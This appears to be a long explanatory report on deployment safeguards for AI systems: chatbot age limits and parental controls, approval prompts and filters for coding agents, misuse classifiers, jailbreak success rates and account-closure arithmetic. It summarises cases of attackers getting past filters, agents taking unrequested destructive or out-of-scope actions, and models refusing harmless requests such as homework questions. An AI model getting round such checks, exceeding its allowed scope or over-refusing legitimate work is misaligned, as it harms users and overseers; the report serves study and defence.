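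The trial would have to be large. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per condition to detect a small average effect, and showing that isolated users respond differently from everyone else would require considerably more. Even then, researchers could learn little about the most serious harm. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm in a year, they would expect about one case in each group of 10,000 people, far too few to detect a reduction. Evidence on such rare events would have to come from companies with millions of users and from health records outside their products.

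### Limits on time

Break reminders and time limits are meant to limit how much people use a chatbot, whatever they believe about it. The case for them rests partly on a correlation reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, which followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers also assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but detected no significant effects from those conditions.

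Heavy use may have made users worse off, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more. A time limit would help in the first case, but in the second it could take away a source of comfort without addressing the original problem. Randomly assigning time limits would help separate the two explanations.

Chen and Gero review research on social media which found that added friction reduced distraction and mindless scrolling but also annoyed people. The result may not carry over to companion chatbots, because leaving a conversation may be harder than stopping a feed of videos.

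Session length could also be the wrong trigger for reminders. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' reports suggest that how often they turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length. A person who opened an app forty times a day for five minutes each time would never see a reminder set to appear after an hour of continuous chat.

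### Age limits and parental controls

Companies can go beyond reminders and remove the risky function for children. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Character.AI would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day at first, then less over the following weeks. The company also promised age checks and a separate version in which teenagers could make videos and stories with characters. Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the age checks would work.

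An age limit has no effect if the company ignores signs of a child's age. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) ran 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. In many of them, automated messages imitated children aged 5 to 11. Some messages stated an age or school year, while others gave only hints, such as a favourite cartoon. The chatbots estimated age with 93% to 99% accuracy from explicit statements. Their accuracy from hints alone rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation went on.

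None of the chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child. All five companies' policies barred children under 13, though Google allowed them to use accounts supervised by a parent. Figueira and colleagues built a working demonstration of a chatbot with an age gate, so technical difficulty does not seem to explain the failure. Their tests averaged fewer than five exchanges, so companies may detect some children later from a longer account history.

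Better age detection would still leave gaps. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) concludes that age checks make it harder, but far from impossible, to reach restricted material. Users can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), or borrow an adult's device or account. A chatbot may also respond badly when a child who has gained access admits their age. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) described a chatbot that continued using sexual language after the user said they were underage.

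But some users quoted in that study felt that age restrictions took away something that helped them cope. They supported stronger protection for minors but wanted companies to target sexual content without removing emotional and creative support. They also asked for alternatives and time to adjust. Character.AI's plan partly met that request by giving teenagers just under four weeks and replacing conversation with other activities. To find out whether gradual withdrawal is safer than a sudden ban, a company would have to compare the two.

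Parental controls let a child keep using the chatbot while involving an adult. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT's controls by having adults pose as children and monitoring a linked parent's inbox. The inbox received no alerts about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech or malware, and only intermittent alerts about physical harm, pornography and health. ChatGPT gave few inappropriate answers in these tests, but it often refused harmless questions, such as those about anatomy homework, and did not notify the parent when it did.

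A parent therefore can't treat a lack of email alerts as proof that nothing has gone wrong. Ersoz and colleagues acknowledge that some alerts may be withheld deliberately. An email about every odd question would leave a teenager with little privacy. An AI model wrote the original test questions, so real children might get different results. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) adds that children often find ways around controls, and cites earlier research in which controls backfired by undermining children's autonomy.

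### Crisis referral and fixed choices

The most direct way to protect a user in immediate danger is to involve another person, but the system must first recognise the danger. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* found significant gaps in chatbots' responses to a scenario about a person at risk of suicide, including a failure to assess the risk. Developers can retrain models to respond better to distress, but a better reply does not by itself bring in another person.

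Subramanian argues for giving users routes to crisis services, trained professionals and trusted adults. Choosing whom to contact is difficult, because automatic messages to parents amount to surveillance and a parent may not be the safest person to involve. A Washington State law will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they issue, but the total won't show whether anybody used a referral or was safer afterwards. A company could learn more by comparing a displayed phone number with a button that starts a call or a trained person who joins the chat, and asking consenting users what happened next.

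Replacing open chat with fixed choices avoids many of these problems. If every option leads to text the company has checked, the product can't slip into romantic conversation or give an unchecked reply to someone in crisis. In *AI's Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot*, Olson (2025) reports that some companies are abandoning chatbots because they worry about liability and losing control, after finding that users could push the bots off topic despite safeguards. Fixed choices work well for checking a bank balance or booking an appointment.

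Such limits would also remove most of what people value in a companion chatbot. Because the product is built on conversation, they amount to withdrawing it, which is roughly what Character.AI announced for its younger users. Whether this prevents injuries depends on where those users go next. A teenager who finds help from friends or a counsellor may be safer, while one who moves to a chatbot with fewer safeguards may be worse off.

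## Does asking people to approve an AI agent's actions prevent harm?

A chatbot harms people mainly through what it leads them to believe or do. An AI agent can also delete files, send out data or spend money itself, so a general warning to its user does little. The usual safeguard is a prompt asking the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Most of the evidence on these prompts is about coding agents, which write and run software, often on a programmer's own computer.

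### How an approval prompt works

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to clear out old build files and compile a project again.

1. The model proposes a command, such as "make clean && make".
2. The harness, a program that runs commands on the model's behalf, checks the proposal against its rules. Some actions, such as searching files, usually need no permission.
3. If no rule settles the matter, the harness pauses and shows the programmer the command. The programmer can typically allow it once, allow it and stop further questions about similar commands, or refuse.
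4. After an approval, the harness runs the command and passes the result to the model, which proposes its next step. After a refusal, the model may look for another way to do the task.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that this cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a session.

An approval prompt shows the command to be run, which may reveal little about its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make", a command that follows instructions stored in a separate file. The same command can delete disposable build files in one project and the source code in another. Even a programmer who reads the prompt carefully can't tell which will happen without opening that file.

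### Why people click through

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so "yes" is usually the right answer and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But people who almost always answer "yes" have little reason to keep reading the prompts. This loss of attention from answering many prompts is called approval fatigue.

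In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said reviewing requests defeats the point of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

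Many people turn off approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. The reports illustrate how prompts fail, but public complaints can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

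People may also become less careful as they review more of an agent's finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while they wrote fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they couldn't measure whether the agents' code had improved, which would justify more approvals.

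### People compared with a filter

Anthropic wanted to know whether a filter could do better than people clicking through approval prompts. Its "auto mode" sends riskier actions to a separate model, which allows or blocks them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

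For the comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

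Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command they were shown. The filter blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the filter's block rate stayed about the same.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare people who saw it early with different people who saw it late. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the decline.

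People are more critical when asked to approve an AI agent's whole plan than a single action. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, though some of those rejections must reflect taste or a change of mind rather than concern about safety.

### What a second safeguard adds

Anthropic also reports that the filter blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused 6 that the filter allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction.

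| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Filter allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If an objection from either the filter or the person is enough to stop a command, the two together catch 943 commands, or 89.6%. The filter alone catches 937, or 89.0%, so adding a person gains 0.6 percentage points, while adding the filter to a person gains 76 points.

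If the filter's misses and people's misses had been unrelated, people would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that the filter allowed, or about 16. They refused only 6, which suggests that the commands the filter missed were also harder than average for people to recognise. Even 16 refusals would have raised the combined total to only about 90.5%. The main problem was that people refused few commands of any kind. On these figures, a law that required human approval of every action, but no filter, would require the weaker of the two safeguards.

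The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a filter in place. They might pay more attention if prompts were rare. Auto mode already asks for human help when the filter has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, but this only shows people actions the filter has caught. To find the 110 commands that both people and the filter missed, someone would have to examine actions the filter allowed, and checking all of those would mean frequent prompts again.

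### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was graded 7 or higher, a range that includes deleting rows from a live database.

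These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk across all sessions. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, reversing auto mode's apparent advantage. Comparing the risk of the two modes requires the actual flagging rates.

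Users also choose which mode to work in. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching from auto mode to checking each action by hand when working on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the dangerous work and could look worse even if manual checks help. The session data are therefore much weaker evidence than the trial.

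### How far the trial's result carries

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The outside vendor offers some protection against bias, but independent researchers would need to repeat the trial. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that people can't safely approve actions every few steps, but points out that the filter missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

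The testers weren't working on their own code, so a wrong approval did them no harm. People who could lose a year's work might check commands more carefully. The 97% approval rate in ordinary use suggests that people working on their own code also seldom refuse, though nobody knows how many of the commands they approved were dangerous.

People have done much better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond its assigned tasks. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of this overreach, while those who decided only on actions that an automated reviewer passed to them blocked about 54%.

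The experiment used few prompts, described each action in plain language, and included overreach in more than a third of the prompts. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many technical ones, which is closer to a programmer's working day. The 13.6% figure therefore applies to those conditions, and better prompts could improve on it.

The filter's 89% also depends on Anthropic's choice of clearly dangerous commands for the test. Many real mistakes happen because the user never said what was off limits. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three products on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as a request to delete old files that didn't say whose. The filters approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope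 actions, the rule the agent broke wasn't stated in the request or in anything the agent had read, so a careful human reviewer with the same information could have missed them too.

In an earlier test, Anthropic found that its filter missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes systems.

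### Fewer questions, asked when the answer matters

Users can prevent many bad proposals by stating limits at the start. Yang and colleagues added a statement to each request specifying what the agent could change, including whose files. The filters then missed 8–26% of the same out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%. When the agents repeated the tasks with these statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But the researchers wrote the statements from the answer key, and real users would leave things out.

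Users may also avoid deciding in advance. One group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, but chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to approval prompts. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action, mostly because its members approved the overreach when asked. The comparison is less certain because Yan recruited some of the group later than the others, but reducing the number of prompts didn't guarantee better decisions.

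The prompts must also explain what is at stake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to send a report to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent built the report from raw invoices that the user had said not to share. In the study, 80 people each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 33% when the prompt added the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, and 24% when it organised the same facts around the action's consequences. The difference between 33% and 24% was too uncertain to establish that reorganising the facts helped.

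Displaying the consequences in the approval prompt raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33. People could spend that long on a few important decisions, but a hundred such prompts would take nearly an hour.

Restricting permissions means fewer decisions depend on anyone's attention. Willison wants agents to run without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone tricked them. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, forbid the most dangerous deletion commands outright. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These practices suggest a staged scheme:

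| Agent's action | Suitable permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read ordinary project files | Allow | Nothing changes |
| Edit project files | Allow, with earlier versions saved | The user can restore them |
| Run an unfamiliar script | Use a filter or a trial run | The command may hide its effects |
| Change a live system or message a customer | Ask a person | Mistakes are costly and hard to reverse |
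| Send passwords outside the company | Forbid | Nobody can recall a leaked secret |

When an agent's actions can be undone, a person can judge what the agent did instead of predicting what it will do. Of the harmful cases whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40% involved permanent loss. Their remedy, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. It shows the agent what each command changed, lets the agent undo mistakes and asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the changes still awaited the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, users faced an average of 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 in ordinary Claude Code.

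Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, runs each command in an isolated environment and gives a separate model a short report of the effects, so it doesn't rely on the agent to notice its own mistakes. Caper then keeps the changes or restores the earlier state. Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which an apparently ordinary tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper, 35.3% with YoloFS when the agent decided what to undo, and 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode. Caper wrongly blocked 1% of matching harmless tasks, while the same model without the report of effects blocked 61.8% of them.

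Restoring a folder can't unsend an email or undo the theft of a password, so Caper disables the network during trial runs. But an agent that has to update a live website must eventually act outside that protected environment. It is better to ask a person for approval then than during the harmless steps before it.

### Does a trained filter count as safety without retraining?

Companies are already using filters to handle routine approvals. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it later became the built-in default on every plan. Gomes and McPeak, who announced a similar feature at the coding company Cursor, also argue that too many permission requests create a safety problem.

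Replacing the person with a filter still only changes how the agent is deployed, and the filter doesn't necessarily need special training. Anthropic describes using an existing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with written criteria. When the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past the filter, Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about the files and systems it was protecting. The filter's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

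The filter still depends on earlier training, since it needs a model that can interpret code and judge what a user meant. A more capable model may not be enough, because Yang and colleagues found that stronger models didn't reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, a stronger model cut misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer the detailed safety checks, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer.

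An agent's training can matter more than automatic review of its actions. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. The review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but GPT-5.6 Sol was still far more vulnerable with it than Anthropic's latest models were without permission checks.

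## Can filters and access rules stop deliberate misuse?

Approval prompts don't stop a user who wants to cause harm, because that user will approve every step. The company hosting the model has to intervene instead. It can do so because every request passes through its computers, but requests to a private copy of an open-weight model do not.

### The path of a harmful request

Suppose someone signs up to a hosted chatbot and asks for help breaking into a hospital's network. A well-defended service has several chances to stop them:

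1. Account checks may require a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity, and may turn away people the company has already banned.
2. An input filter reads the request. It is usually a classifier, a small AI model that sorts requests into harmful and harmless.
3. The main model may refuse, because its developer trained it to decline such requests.
4. An output filter reads the answer. It can catch a request that looked innocent but produced something dangerous.
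5. Software and human analysts later review activity across many conversations.
6. The company closes the account if the review finds misuse.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a filter flags a query to Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This makes a mistaken block less disruptive, but the substitute model then needs good defences too. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), a post by paddo on a software blog, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 was on the substitute.

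Users can sometimes persuade a model not to refuse. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this doesn't disable its filters, which run separately from the model. The separation proved useful in a test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes requests for help with evading biological screening. With the filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused them. Every version with the full production safeguards refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Until that update, the filters were the service's only working protection against these requests.

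Later review can find misuse that no single message reveals. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the work voluntarily, and Gounder points out that no law provides an equivalent safeguard.

### Limited release to vetted users

Filters are least effective when attackers and defenders ask for the same thing, such as a program that finds weaknesses in a network. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, note that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. A company can avoid this problem by checking who is asking.

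Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two offerings of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, security teams can use the same application to unlock advanced capabilities on several other models. This is a clear example of a deployment-level measure, because two customers can use identical weights under different restrictions.

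Vetting can fail because an approved user can abuse their access or have their password stolen. The users in Anthropic's five biology cases were scientists, so professional credentials are not proof of a safe purpose. Companies still need to monitor the users they approve.

### How often attackers get through

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten tries. The figure comes from developers' own tests of prompt injection on models released between April 2024 and July 2025. They define prompt injection broadly, as inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a user can get help with a weapon.

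Newer tests measure that directly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. The last column below converts the biological figure to the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds, assuming the tries are independent.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons, one try | Biological weapons, one try | Biological weapons, ten tries |
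|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 47% |

The two OpenAI models do better than the older figure, and Gemini 4 Neon is close to it, but the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

Products differ widely in how well they resist misuse. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest with 24 models, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Oathout and colleagues sent models 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%.

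The research organisation FAR.AI measured security by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of the four models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood the attacks. Breaking the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Attackers who can choose between services will choose the weakest, so one company's excellent filters may only send them elsewhere. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use.

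These rates measure how often the model gives forbidden answers, which may be wrong or useless. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing the model as a coding agent, which is how attackers use it, and having experts judge whether what it builds is dangerous.

Companies can repair a filter quickly, which is an advantage over retraining the model. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide a way to exploit one. Their report prompted the export controls that took the model offline. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Poireault reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) that the government lifted the controls after 19 days, and paddo says the returning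 model had the same weights. But the 99% figure applies only to one known technique, and the next attacker will try a different one.

### An illustration: closing accounts

A simple calculation suggests that closing accounts should help a great deal. The numbers here are an illustration and don't describe any real service. Suppose that ten independent tries succeed half the time. If *p* is the chance of success on each try, then

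1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 0.067, or 6.7%.

If the company closes the account after three tries, the attacker's chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.067)³ ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

The rule cuts the attacker's chance from 50% to 19% without changing the model. But it limits tries per account, so an attacker who opens four accounts gets twelve tries and a 56% chance. Closing accounts therefore works better when opening one requires a verified identity, which is difficult to replace, than when it requires only a free email address.

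Attackers also learn from failed attempts. Someone who sees which wording triggers a block can change it, so a later try may be more likely to work. They can also practise on another company's model and arrive with an attack that already works. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Of those messages, 2.8% broke a safeguard, but only 1,179 people ever succeeded, averaging 133 successes each. Persistence probably explains part of the gap between participants, since some may have sent very few messages. Even so, the most capable attackers are a greater threat than the average rate suggests, while nearly everyone else is less of one.

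The rule also assumes that the company notices each failed attempt and that its filter rarely flags innocent people. The second assumption is a serious problem for any service with many users.

### An illustration: blocking harmless requests

Suppose a service receives a billion requests and 10,000 of them, or 1 in 100,000, are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. These numbers are also invented for illustration.

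| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,500 | About 5 million |
| Allowed | 500 | About 995 million |

The filter is accurate by most standards, yet only about 1 in 530 of the requests it blocks is harmful. This is because harmless requests are so much more common that wrongly blocking a small share of them produces far more blocks than all the real misuse does.

This weakens the rule about closing accounts. A customer who makes 1,000 harmless requests should expect about five mistaken blocks, so closing every account after three would shut out most such customers. If a second filter had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, blocking only the requests that both filters flagged would reduce the wrongly blocked requests to about 25,000, while still stopping 9,025 harmful ones. The gain would be smaller if the filters shared some mistakes.

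Developers may also make a filter cautious on purpose. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively at launch, knowing they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" that lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. The company can widen the margin to catch more attacks or narrow it to block fewer legitimate users. For biology, Anthropic accepted a high number of mistaken blocks at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. The filter that fixed Amazon's jailbreak also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

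Safeguards against misuse also hinder some people whose work has nothing to do with the danger. paddo cites Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks that involved no cybersecurity.

Hidden filters are worse for honest users than visible ones, because users can't tell a restricted answer from a poor one. Anthropic at first hid the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. After complaints, it apologised and made them visible, as Fortune (2026) reported. But visible blocks give attackers more feedback, so a company has to weigh fairness to its customers against what it reveals.

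Mistaken blocks of harmless prompts can become less common after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most results barely changed between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model's answer rate on the harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

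Tests have to count both harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused, because a service that refused everything would look perfectly safe if only the first were counted. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and includes a test of whether refusals survive common attacks.

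### Filters that follow a written policy

An ordinary classifier learns fixed categories of harm in training, so adding a rule usually requires new examples and retraining. Some newer filters instead receive a written policy with each conversation. A gaming forum could add a sentence to the policy banning advice on cheating, and the filter could apply it immediately.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained small filters to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, then tested them on policies absent from the training data, such as a ban on tax advice. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a filter catches more violations and raises fewer false alarms. The reasoning filter scored 0.878, while a similar filter that gave its verdict directly scored 0.845. A version trained on only 500 examples scored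 0.864. A company can therefore train such a filter with fairly few examples and later change many of its rules by editing text.

Longer policies are much harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The filter had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke. The easiest policies had about 16 separate rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrote the policy in an invented vocabulary that the filter had to learn from the text.

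In one example, a chatbot advises a user on using a named person's social media posts. A basic rule requires the chatbot to say that it isn't giving legal advice. If the user is under deadline pressure, an exception replaces that rule and requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers approve. To judge the conversation correctly, a filter has to detect the deadline pressure and apply the exception.

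| Filter | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Each percentage is the share of cases in which the filter named every broken rule and no others. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a specialised filter, failed almost completely when rules depended on each other. It did far better when it was given one rule at a time with the relevant parts of the policy, but this takes many more calls to the model.

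GPT-5.5 failed the test on 87% of the worst conversations, but it wouldn't necessarily let all of them through. The conversations broke about six rules on average, and a filter that spotted five of them would fail the test but could still block the conversation. Exact answers matter more when different violations have different consequences, such as a warning for one and a closed account for another.

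Filters often matched keywords without checking who had said them, so GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had only quoted or rejected it. Filters also commonly applied exceptions when only one phrase fitted. A company writing a filter policy would benefit from keeping its rules short and independent, and from testing each change before relying on it.

### Filters that predict consequences

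A filter that judges one action at a time can miss harm that emerges several steps later. Predictive filters are meant to catch such harm by forecasting the consequences of an agent's actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this idea on digital office work and simulated household tasks in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). In one setup, the agent could see a forecast and decide whether to use it. In the other, a filter blocked any action forecast to lead to a violation and made the agent propose a different one.

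The table compares agents without forecasts to agents under the blocking arrangement. The first two result columns are scores out of 100, and the last is the share of household tasks confirmed as completed safely.

| Agent's model | Following safety rules, office work | Completing tasks, office work | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
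| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking made all four agents follow the rules better in office work, but in household tasks it helped only Gemini complete more tasks safely. Showing agents the forecast without blocking any actions lowered the office safety score for two of the four. Blocking is also expensive to run because it increased the amount of text the models processed by about 6.3 times in office work and 3.2 times in household tasks.

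The forecasts were less accurate further into the future. Some of the safety gains remained even when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come simply from making an agent reconsider. A check that needs less computation could also do that. None of these agents had a malicious user, and harm would presumably be harder to forecast if a user split a harmful project into innocent-looking steps.

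### When another business runs the product

Everything so far assumes that the developer also runs the product. Many people use a model through another business's app, which sends their requests to the developer. The developer knows the business but may know nothing about the person typing. If that person misuses the app, the developer can either close the business's account, which would cut off all its other users, or rely on the business to find the culprit.

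The Center for American Progress report *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) examined the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. All six offered filters and other safety tools, but businesses could generally leave them off. Only Microsoft reviewed and approved requests to weaken its monitoring, and it limited approval to seven narrow uses.

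Reports of misuse also might not reach the model's developer. ChatGPT users could report harmful content to OpenAI, but users of Snapchat's My AI, which used OpenAI's model, reported it to Snapchat, and OpenAI didn't require businesses to forward such reports. A business that had broken the developer's rules had little incentive to pass on the evidence. The review is more than two years old, so individual policies may have changed, but responsibility is still divided wherever one company supplies the model and another runs the product.

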